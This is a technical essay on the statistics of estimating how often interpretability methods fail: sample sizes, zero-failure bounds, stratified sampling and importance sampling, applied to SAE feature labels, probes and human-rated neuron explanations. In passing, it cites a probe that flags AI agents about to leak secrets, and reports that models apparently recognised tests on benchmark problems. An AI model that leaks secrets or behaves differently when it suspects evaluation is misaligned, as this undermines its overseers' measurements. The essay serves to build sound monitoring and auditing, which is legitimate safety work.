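# Sampling design for estimating failure rates of interpretability methods

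## What a failure rate is and how many tokens it takes to measure one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. An interpretability method is a procedure for reaching claims about those internals, such as that a language model is representing a drug overdose at a certain point in a text, or that a certain group of its components produces a certain answer. A method's failure rate is the share of cases in which the claim it produces is wrong. Nobody can check every case, so investigators have to estimate the rate from a sample. Sampling design is the choice of which cases to sample and how many. Most of its theory comes from survey statistics and industrial quality control, and interpretability researchers have adopted only part of it.

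A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The model's output depends on these activations, but a person can't tell what they mean just by looking at them. Researchers use four kinds of method to try to interpret them.

### Four kinds of method and how they fail

A feature explanation is a short description of one direction in a model's activation space. The directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with an average of twenty active on each token. A researcher or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and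 gives it a label such as "medication doses". The label serves as a prediction of when the feature will be active. If a token concerns a medication dose and the feature is inactive, the prediction is a false alarm. If the feature is active on a token unrelated to doses, the label has missed part of what the feature does.

A circuit is a part of the network that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by overwriting activations at one place in the network and checking whether the output changes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical triage by language models, counts this "activation patching" among the techniques for tracing causal pathways. A proposed circuit can be wrong by leaving out a component the behaviour depends on (a miss) or by including one that contributes nothing (a false alarm). For single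 inputs, one can run the circuit without the rest of the network and count a failure whenever its output differs from the full model's by more than a set tolerance.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe to warn when an AI agent, pressed by another agent, is about to disclose a secret. A disclosure without a warning is a miss, and a warning without a disclosure is a false alarm. Every secret in the experiment is an exact string, so a text search can determine which calls disclosed one.

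The newest methods are language models that describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer free-form questions about activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models. One turns an activation into a written explanation, the other rebuilds the activation from that explanation alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. A false statement in the explanation is a false alarm. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes an example in which an explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

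*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of such false claims does not decrease with training, and Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims by extending the method. Misses are harder to notice because an omission leaves no wrong sentence to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents blind spots for particular concepts, where an oracle fails to report what it should be able to read from the activations. A fluent answer is also weak evidence of a correct one, because oracles frequently answer even when their confidence is low, according to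 earlier work quoted in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026).

Auditors have to decide what counts as wrong before the test. An explanation may get the theme right but invent the details. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the text supports thematic claims more often than specific ones, so Anthropic reads its explanations for themes rather than single claims. An auditor who counts wrong themes will therefore tend to find a lower failure rate than one who counts wrong details in the same explanations. If auditors choose the criterion after seeing the results, they can pick whichever one gives the rate they prefer.

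Misses and false alarms also need separate rates because they have different denominators. A miss can occur only where the property is present, and a false alarm only where it is absent. Of the 200 real patient messages that Basu and colleagues collected, 12 described a hazard, so an audit of a hazard probe on those messages would have 12 chances to find a miss and 188 to find a false alarm. The two errors are also seldom equally serious. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) discuss software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Letting a minor through is a legal matter, while stopping an adult takes some of a shop assistant's time. They require no errors on a test set of minors, and only then report what share of adults gets through unchecked.

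### The population and the unit

A failure rate is a fraction, so it is meaningful only if we specify what it is a fraction of. Part of that specification is the target population, which is the set of inputs the rate is meant to apply to, weighted by how often they naturally occur.

The study by Basu and colleagues shows how much a failure rate can depend on the population used to measure it. Besides real messages, it used 200 cases that a physician wrote for the study, 132 of which contained a hazard. Suppose a probe misses half of all hazards and never errs on harmless messages. Its overall failure rate would be 33% on the written cases and 3% on the real messages. Among hazards alone, the rate would be 50% in both sets. Each of these rates is correct only for its own population. The rate of a finding, as opposed to a failure, can vary in a similar way. Anthropic reports that explanations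 indicated the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but on less than 1% of real conversations.

A failure rate also depends on the sampling unit, which the investigator draws independently and counts once. The unit may be a token, a document, a conversation or a task. In episodes where the agent never gives in, Raghav's probe flags 5.5% of the agent's calls to the model, but 59% of the episodes contain at least one flag. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer has to check 5.5% of the calls in these episodes. If a flag halts the agent instead, 59% of these episodes are interrupted.

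Converting between the false-alarm rate per occasion and the rate per task requires knowing the number of occasions and how the alarms depend on each other. Gao (2026) works through the general case in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If a task has n independent occasions for a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 5% rate per occasion becomes 22.6% with five occasions, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if that is smaller). Raghav's median episode has 23 calls, so a nominal 5% rate per call would put a flag in about 69% of episodes if flags were independent. The observed share is lower because flags cluster in the same episodes. By the same formula, a written explanation with five independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, has a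 22.6% chance of containing at least one false claim.

### How many units a clean result needs

Once the population and unit are fixed, the most basic design is simple random sampling. The investigator draws n units from the population, giving every unit the same chance of selection, and estimates the failure rate as the number of failures divided by n. If the true rate is 1% and n is 1,000, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points.

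Good methods often produce no failures in a sample of practical size. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and so is the usual textbook margin of error, because it is calculated from the estimate. That margin is misleading, because the true rate may still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients were unharmed, and derive an upper bound to report instead of zero.

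The derivation takes three lines. If each unit fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, choose n so large that a clean sample would be a rare accident at that rate:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality turns round in the last step because ln(1 − p) is negative.

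| Failure rate to rule out | Units needed if none fails | Units needed if one fails | 3 divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | 3 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many units. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 1% or higher, at most one in twenty samples of 299 units would contain no failures. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, which would depend on prior beliefs about the rate.

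The formula can also be solved for the failure rate, which gives an upper confidence bound once the sample has been checked. If n units show no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For 90% confidence, 0.10 replaces 0.05. Carter and Woolson plan a pilot study of a treatment to protect patients from a cancer drug that can damage the hearing of up to 31% of them. If seven treated patients have no hearing loss, the rate is below 31% at 90% confidence. In the triage study, catching all twelve real hazards would still leave a miss rate of up to 22% possible at 95% confidence.

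The last column of the table is the "rule of three". After a sample with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule to the medical literature of 1975 and notes that regulators prescribe it for side effects that no trial participant showed. The rule is also used for false alarms. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), on finding hidden data centres through the power grid, counts no false positives in 336 hours and concludes that the hourly rate is below about 0.9%.

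Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the formula to set the size of three simulated test sets, with 60, 600 and 1,500 minors whose estimated ages are their true ages plus random noise. They treat it only as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, and a 17-year-old is more easily taken for an adult than a 12-year-old. They filled each set with equal numbers from each year of age. If units are instead drawn at random from the population, each draw fails with probability p, the population average, however much the units differ. The formula then needs only the assumption that trials are independent.

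A cleverer analysis alone does not reduce the number of units needed. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection with laser scanners, observes that the zero-failure number is the minimum for any test that is valid for every distribution of errors and in which fewer errors never count as worse evidence. Using fewer units requires drawing them differently or assuming more about them.

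### When some units fail

One failure in 299 does not ruin an audit, but it changes the bound. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the reasoning above. Having seen k failures in n units, find the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly 0.05:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. That value is the upper bound. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)^n survives, and the zero-failure formula returns. For 300 units the bound is 1.0% after no failures, 1.6% after one and 2.6% after three, although the plain estimate after three failures is 1%. The interval never covers the true rate less often than promised, and the price is that it is often somewhat wider than necessary.

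A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its ends, so its upper end is higher than a one-sided bound. For three failures in 300, the two-sided interval is 0.2% to 2.9%. Readers who compare published figures need to know which kind each one is. Basu and colleagues tried to repair 79 missed hazards by adjusting SAE features and repaired none. They give the repair rate as 0 to 4.6%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.8%, almost entirely because their interval is two-sided and the rule of three is one-sided.

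An auditor has to fix the sample size before seeing any results. Suppose the auditor plans to test 299 units, finds one failure, and extends the sample to 473 because the table allows one failure at that size. A method with a true failure rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### From units to tokens

In safety work, the contexts of interest are often so rare that a simple random sample contains few or none of them. If a context occurs once per million tokens, about 99% of random samples of 10,000 tokens will miss it, as will 37% of samples of a million tokens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the general point that once a probability falls well below 1/n, the average over n random samples is almost always zero, so a probability of 10^−10 looks the same as one of 10^−20.

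Measuring the failure rate in a rare context takes far fewer judged tokens if a simple rule, such as a keyword search, first finds occurrences of the context in a large body of text, and only those go to a judge. For a once-per-million context, collecting 300 occurrences requires scanning about 300 million tokens but judging only 300. If the method is right on all 300, and they are independent, its failure rate within the context is below 1% with 95% confidence. Fewer than one in 100 million tokens overall are then failures in this context. A simple random sample would need about 300 million judged tokens to support the same statement.

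The saving depends on the rule. The judge never sees occurrences that the rule misses, so the bound does not cover them. A keyword search for overdoses that misses slang and misspellings narrows the target population to overdoses described in standard words and spelling.

Scanning and labelling use different resources. Scanning takes computer time, but a probe needs very little because, as Gao points out, it can reuse the forward pass, the computation that the model performs anyway when it processes a text. Natural language autoencoders need far more because they generate hundreds of tokens to explain each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run them over every token of a long transcript. At 300 generated tokens per activation, explaining 300 million activations would take 90 billion tokens. Running the autoencoder only on the 300 hits would take 90,000.

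Labelling usually requires human judgement. In the triage study, three board-certified physicians labelled every case independently and settled their disagreements by consensus. If each physician spent two minutes per case, 300 cases would take a total of 30 hours, and 300 million cases would take 30 million hours. Some labels take almost no effort, like a string search for a leaked secret. Others take a lot of effort at any scale. Anthropic concedes that a claim about what a model was reasoning internally is much harder to verify than whether a phrase occurs in a text.

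The 300 occurrences must also be independent, and tokens from the same text are not. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, split newswire stories into halves and counted words. In 1990, the name "Noriega" appeared in about 0.8% of second halves, but in 71% of those where the first half had mentioned it. Rare contexts cluster in the same way. Church found the effect strongest for distinctive names and other words that carry a text's content, which are also the words a search for a safety-relevant context would use.

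Activations behave the same way. Luo and colleagues found that after an SAE feature becomes active, the activations on later tokens stay aligned with its direction. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control text pieced together from sentences of different documents, so part of it comes from the continuity of the document. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the standard SAE training objective nonetheless treats successive tokens as independent, despite the temporal structure of language. If a method misreads one token in a document, it may well misread the next for the same reason. The triage study trained its SAE on 62,662 token activations, but they came from 400 cases, so the effective sample size for bounding a failure rate is much closer to 400 than to 62,662.

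The effective sample size depends on how similar the tokens within a document are. The simple remedy is to make the document the unit and judge one randomly chosen occurrence of the context in each. This requires scanning more text. If the context occurs three times on average in the documents that contain it, 300 documents hold 900 occurrences, so at one occurrence per million tokens the scan grows from 300 million tokens to about 900 million, while the judge still sees 300 occurrences. The failure rate also means something different, because a document with one occurrence now counts as much as a document with twenty. A method that fails mainly in documents where the context occurs often will have a lower failure rate by this measure than if every occurrence counted equally.

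## Testing explanations of language-model features across weak and strong activations

A feature's label is unusually easy to test, because running the original network on a text shows whether the feature is active there. One language model, the explainer, writes the label, and a second, the scorer, uses it to predict whether the feature will be active on other texts. Choosing those texts is harder. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. A hundred random contexts will therefore usually contain no activation, and a scorer that always predicts "inactive" will make no mistakes on them.

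### From the strongest excerpts to the whole range

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI explained neurons, the individual units of a network, instead of SAE features. They tested the explanations mainly where activations were strongest. GPT-4 wrote each explanation after reading five 64-token excerpts from among those on which the neuron was most active. The scorer then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of ten more excerpts, five strongly activating and five random. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This "top-and-random" scoring needs few excerpts because half are certain to contain activations, but Paulo and colleagues point out that it introduces bias. OpenAI's announcement of the work covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and over 1,000 of the explanations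 score at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active, which leaves open how well it accounts for weaker activations.

At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out to correct this. They had noticed that many neurons appear to have a single meaning in their strongest examples and turn out to have several when one looks further down. They therefore divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into equal intervals and sampled from each. In a manual test with 11 intervals, one annotator, who did not know which items were neurons and which were SAE features, scored 412 intervals from 162 of them. An automated test used Claude 2 as both explainer and scorer, with separate examples for the two tasks:

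| Where the examples came from | To write the explanation | To score it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve weaker intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The last group of examples checks for labels that are too broad. If a feature is active on "the" only in texts about machine learning, the group includes "the" in other texts, where the scorer should predict no activation.

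A sample like this is very different from natural text, so Bricken and colleagues also tried reweighting it. Random examples received a weight of 1. Each example from an interval received a weight equal to the share of tokens on which the feature is active, multiplied by the share of the feature's activations in that interval. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the fifty examples from intervals then have less than 0.05% of the total weight. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the ten random examples, and a scorer can do well on those by predicting zero nearly everywhere. Their main results are unweighted, and the reweighted scores are in an appendix.

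In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a simpler test called detection, in which the scorer picks out whole passages on which the feature should be active instead of predicting a value for every token. For each feature, the test uses five passages from each decile of the activation distribution and 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. Deciles contain equal numbers of activations, so drawing equally from them preserves the natural mix of weak and strong activations. The proportion of the 50 active passages that the scorer recognises therefore directly estimates the label's recall, the share of all the feature's activations that the label covers. Anthropic's intervals instead have equal widths, and because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, drawing equally from those intervals overrepresents strong activations.

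Detection is also much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later doubled the active passages to ten per decile and used 100 inactive ones. Some features activate too rarely for this design. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features in one large SAE were active at most 200 times and 15% were never active.

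### What the strongest activations hide

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. If the strongest activations all follow "don't", an explainer given only those examples will produce the narrow label, and testing it on other strong activations will not reveal the error.

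Paulo and colleagues measured this effect on more than 500 features. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the active ones, increasingly so towards the weak deciles. Explanations written from the whole range did better in those deciles, though some became too vague to be useful. Some failures on weak activations may come from the SAE rather than the label. Bricken and colleagues also found weak activations less consistent with their interpretations, and suggest that an SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the one the model uses, a mismatch that a better label would not fix.

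A test that uses only strong activations cannot detect that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The correct label is "pet", but "animal" also fits all three active pictures, so its recall is perfect. The error shows up only when the inactive pictures are included. "Animal" predicts activation on all six pictures, but the neuron is active on only three, so the label's precision is 50%.

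They then tested whether 18 common metrics can detect such errors. Each check starts from correct marks showing which inputs contain the concept. One check deletes half the marks at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The other doubles the number of marks by adding new ones to random inputs, to imitate a label that is too broad. A metric passes if each check lowers its score for more than 90% of real neurons and more than 90% of simulated ones. Only five metrics passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall by itself failed because its score never dropped when marks were added.

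Correlation passed or failed depending on how the inputs were sampled. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it over uniformly sampled inputs, extra marks lowered it for 99.9% of real neurons. With top-and-random scoring, which used 25 of the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly and 25 random ones, extra marks lowered it for only 60%. The researchers think this explains why OpenAI's explanations with very high top-and-random scores had fairly low F1 scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). That paper treats each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs about a concept and on no others.

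### Balanced samples and natural frequencies

Adding inactive passages to a test helps detect labels that are too broad, but using similar numbers of active and inactive passages overstates a label's precision on natural text, where active passages are much rarer. Suppose a scorer using a certain label flags 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. If half the test passages are active, its precision, the share of flagged passages that are active, is about 95%. If the feature is instead active in one passage in 10,000, as in natural text, a million passages contain 100 active ones, of which the scorer flags 90, and 999,900 inactive ones, of which it flags 49,995. Its precision is then about 0.2%.

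EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages recognised and the share of inactive passages rejected. In this example it is 92.5% at either frequency, so it does not reveal the problem. It was also among the metrics that failed the check with added marks. For a feature active in one context in 10,000, adding random contexts to a perfect label until it covers twice as many contexts halves its precision but lowers balanced accuracy only from 100% to 99.995%.

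The recall and the false-alarm rate from a balanced test are still valid, since each comes from its own group of contexts. An auditor can combine them with the feature's natural frequency to calculate precision, but this requires a very accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. For half the positive predictions to be right in the example, the rate would have to be about 0.009%. By the zero-failure formula, 100 inactive passages without a false alarm only show that the rate is below 3%, and at 3% the precision would be 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.009% takes about 33,000 such passages. Most random passages are also easy to reject because they are unrelated to the label. EleutherAI has experimented with harder ones, taken from features with similar directions. Hard passages reveal errors sooner, but the auditor has to reweight them to estimate the natural false-alarm rate, as in importance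 sampling with an easily computed proxy.

The relevant number depends on how people use the label. A researcher who sees an active feature and wants to know what the text is about relies on recall. Someone who uses a "harmful requests" feature as a monitor instead needs to know whether the feature will be active when a harmful request arrives.

### Matching texts that leave the feature inactive

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) investigated that reverse question without labels, so a badly worded label could not distort the answer. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens. Ten were the strongest, and the other five came from a draw that favoured stronger activations. A language model then wrote ten new texts of the same kind as the examples. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those texts that activate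 it.

Most features did well, including in an SAE with a million features. But of the 1,347 features in that SAE whose explanations scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of 0.2 or less. Some of these low scores must be due to chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.85, roughly the average for SAEs of this size, and the texts were independent, about 13 would score 0.5 or below by chance and practically none 0.2 or below. Most of the low scores are therefore probably real. High scores are also uncertain, since a feature that is active on all ten texts could still miss up to 26% of such texts, at 95% confidence.

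The generated texts might also have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had human annotators compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples. The annotators rated 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, and rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". One known cause of such failures to activate is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead. Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity on average, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

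These averages don't cover all features, because Tian and colleagues left out those with fewer than 15 examples and those that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. In the SAE with a million features, this removed about 79% of the 10,000 features they had sampled. Most of the examples were strong activations, so the generated texts probably resemble strong activations too, and sensitivity could differ for weaker ones.

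### How many units each stratum needs

All these tests sample separately from groups such as deciles or inactive passages. In survey statistics the groups are called strata, and there is a formula for how many units to draw from each. Let W_h be stratum h's share of the population, n_h the number of units drawn from it at random, and p̂_h the share of those units that fail. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

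p̂ = Σ W_h · p̂_h.

If draws are independent and strata are large, its variance is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² · S_h² / n_h, where S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h)

and p_h is the true failure rate in the stratum. For a fixed total n, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h · S_h:

n_h = n · W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k.

This method is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It samples more units from strata that are large or whose outcomes vary a lot. The tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and EleutherAI use fixed sample sizes instead, so the feature-label example that follows is only an illustration.

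Suppose a feature labeled "medication doses" is inactive in 99% of the contexts in a medical text collection. It is active in another 0.9% that describe ordinary doses and in 0.1% that describe overdoses. A keyword search can find the overdose contexts. The scorer's predictions are wrong in 0.1% of the inactive contexts, 2% of the ordinary-dose contexts and 20% of the overdose contexts. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.009 × 2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.137%.

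The values of W_h · S_h are 0.0313, 0.00126 and 0.0004. With 3,000 units to distribute, the optimal allocation is 2,849 inactive contexts, 115 ordinary doses and 36 overdoses. The table compares this allocation with other designs, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Design | Inactive / ordinary / overdose | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, overdose rate |
|---|---|---|---|
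| Simple random sample (expected numbers) | 2,970 / 27 / 3 | 0.068 | about 23 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,849 / 115 / 36 | 0.060 | 6.7 |
| Equal allocation | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.099 | 1.3 |
| Compromise | 2,400 / 300 / 300 | 0.064 | 2.3 |

Overdoses get so few units because they contribute little to the overall rate, even with a failure rate of 20%. Drawing 1,000 of them makes the overall estimate worse than simple random sampling would. Oversampling a rare stratum is therefore useful only for other aims, such as estimating the stratum's own failure rate, which 36 units would put at 20% plus or minus 13 percentage points. Another aim is to give more weight to serious errors. If one error on an overdose matters as much as 100 errors elsewhere, multiplying that stratum's W_h by 100 raises its optimal sample size to about 1,650.

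An auditor who wants both rates does not have to give up much. The compromise design estimates the overdose rate almost three times as precisely as Neyman allocation does, and its overall estimate is still better than that of a simple random sample. (An upper confidence bound for the overall rate takes a further step, because each stratum's uncertainty has to enter it.)

Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the audit is supposed to find. Auditors can estimate them from a small pilot sample, but this is risky when failures are rare. A pilot of 100 inactive contexts has a 90% chance of showing no failures. The estimated S_h would then be zero, and the formula would assign no units to the stratum that contains 72% of all failures. It is safer to use a cautious guess above zero for S_h.

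### Strata that do not help

Stratification improves an estimate only if the strata differ in what the auditor is measuring. Ekman (2026) gives an example from processor design in *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling*. Engineers estimate how fast a program will run on a new chip by simulating a few short stretches of it. A common method groups stretches that execute similar code and simulates one from each group. For about half of the ten programs tested, choosing one stretch at random from each of 20 groups gave a wider margin of error than choosing 20 at random from the whole program. For one program, the margin exceeded 70% in one trial. When Ekman grouped the stretches by measured performance instead, most margins were below 10%.

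Under the variance formula, stratifying can make an estimate less precise when one unit is drawn from every stratum. This is equal allocation, which gives a large, varied stratum no more units than a small, uniform one. With allocation in proportion to size, poor strata would fail to improve precision but wouldn't reduce it. Ekman's code-based groups also did better with several units in each. They needed 6,818 simulations to bring the margin of error within 1.5 times that of a random sample of 24,079. A random sample would need about 10,700 simulations to reach that wider margin, and performance-based groups needed 1,917.

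For feature labels, activation strength is a good variable for finding misses, since recall falls towards the weak deciles. It can't help find false alarms, because the activation is zero in every inactive context. In the example of medication doses, 72% of the failures are in the single stratum of inactive contexts. Splitting that stratum requires another variable, such as how closely a text resembles the label. Paulo and colleagues already calculate this kind of similarity with a small language model to score explanations using little compute, and it could also be used to form strata.

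### Noise between repeated runs

Even with a good design, repeating a test gives a different score because the sample and the models' answers change. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures this variation for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, the paper multiplies s√2 by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. Two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 · s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

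| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Classifying texts with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Predicting activations from explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading correlation, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one concept but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

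An SAE whose explanations score 0.85 is therefore not reliably better than one whose explanations score 0.839. For the last test in the table, the minimum reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. The two classification tests differ in several ways, but Chanin attributes part of the improvement to the larger number of datasets.

The explanation test draws 1,000 features at random in each run. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in all five runs, the standard deviation across runs fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that most of the variance came from the choice of features and the rest from the language models. On a smaller SAE, however, the standard deviation was 0.003 whether or not the features stayed the same. Five runs are too few to separate the two sources of variance well.

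A repeatable score can still be a poor measure of quality. In a smaller version of the explanation test, an ordinary SAE scored 0.790, while an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active features per token, scored 0.694. Most of the score therefore required no learned features.

Repeated runs on one SAE also miss the variation between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, with different seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and the explanation test was not one of them. The trained SAE is the sampling unit for any claim that one design yields better explanations than another, so a hundred runs of the test on one SAE of each design still provide only one unit per design.

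## Choosing which images to show human raters of neuron explanations

Tests of language-model features can spread their examples widely because a language model can score a hundred extra passages for a fraction of a cent. Researchers who explain neurons in image classifiers often rely on human raters, who must be paid for every example. A rater sees a label, such as "ibex", with a set of images, and selects the ones that contain an ibex. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) worked out which images to show so that a small number of ratings is enough.

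The images are the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, having a batch of 15 images rated costs $0.06, or $0.004 per rating. Three ratings of every photograph would cost $600 for a single label, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

### Why a random sample of images fails

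The study scores a label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. Let a_i be the activation on image i, and let c_i be 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it does not. Subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation gives ā_i and c̄_i. The correlation over N images is

ρ = (1/N) Σ ā_i · c̄_i.

Correlation over uniformly sampled inputs was one of the few metrics that passed the researchers' earlier checks for labels that are too narrow or too broad. For a rarely active neuron, a plain failure rate would be close to zero even if the label fitted no image.

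Each ImageNet category has 50 validation photographs, so about one photograph in 1,000 shows an ibex. For a concept this rare, the standardized label c̄ is about 31.6 on images that contain it and −0.03 on the others. One ibex photograph therefore affects the correlation as much as a thousand other photographs whose activations are equally far from the mean. But a uniform sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no ibex, in which case all the labels are the same and the correlation is undefined.

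### Drawing informative images and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws more of the informative images and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the aim is to find the average of a quantity h(x) over a target population in which x has probability p(x). Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q(x), the proposal distribution, leaves the average unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x).

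The right-hand side is an average under q. An investigator can therefore draw n images from q, multiply each h(x_i) by its importance weight p(x_i)/q(x_i), and take the mean. An image ten times as likely under q as under p has a weight of one tenth. This works for any q that gives a nonzero probability to every image where p(x)h(x) is not zero.

The choice of q determines how precise the estimate is. The variance of one weighted draw is

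Σ p(x)² h(x)² / q(x) − μ².

Only the first term depends on q. It is the average under q of the square of p|h|/q, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which here is (Σ p|h|)². The two are equal when p|h|/q is the same for every image that q can draw. The best proposal is therefore

q*(x) ∝ p(x) · |h(x)|.

For a failure rate, h(x) is 1 if the method fails on x and 0 otherwise. The best proposal then draws only failures, each with weight μ, so a single draw gives the exact failure rate, but using it would require knowing every failure in advance. The correlation has a similar problem because its best proposal is proportional to |ā · c̄|. The network supplies the activations, but the concept labels are unknown until the raters provide them.

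Oikarinen and colleagues use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, as a cheap stand-in for those labels. Running it over the whole image set takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They then mix the resulting distribution with uniform sampling:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x).

This design matches the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 13 times fewer images. SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias the weighted averages, because the weights use each image's actual probability of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the loss of precision by grouping the 2,048 neurons of one layer according to SigLIP's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the concept above one without it (0.5 is chance). The table gives the average relative error of the correlation with 180 images per neuron.

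| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 40.8% | 35.1% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 44.7% | 29.9% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51.3% | 21.0% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 67.7% | 8.9% |

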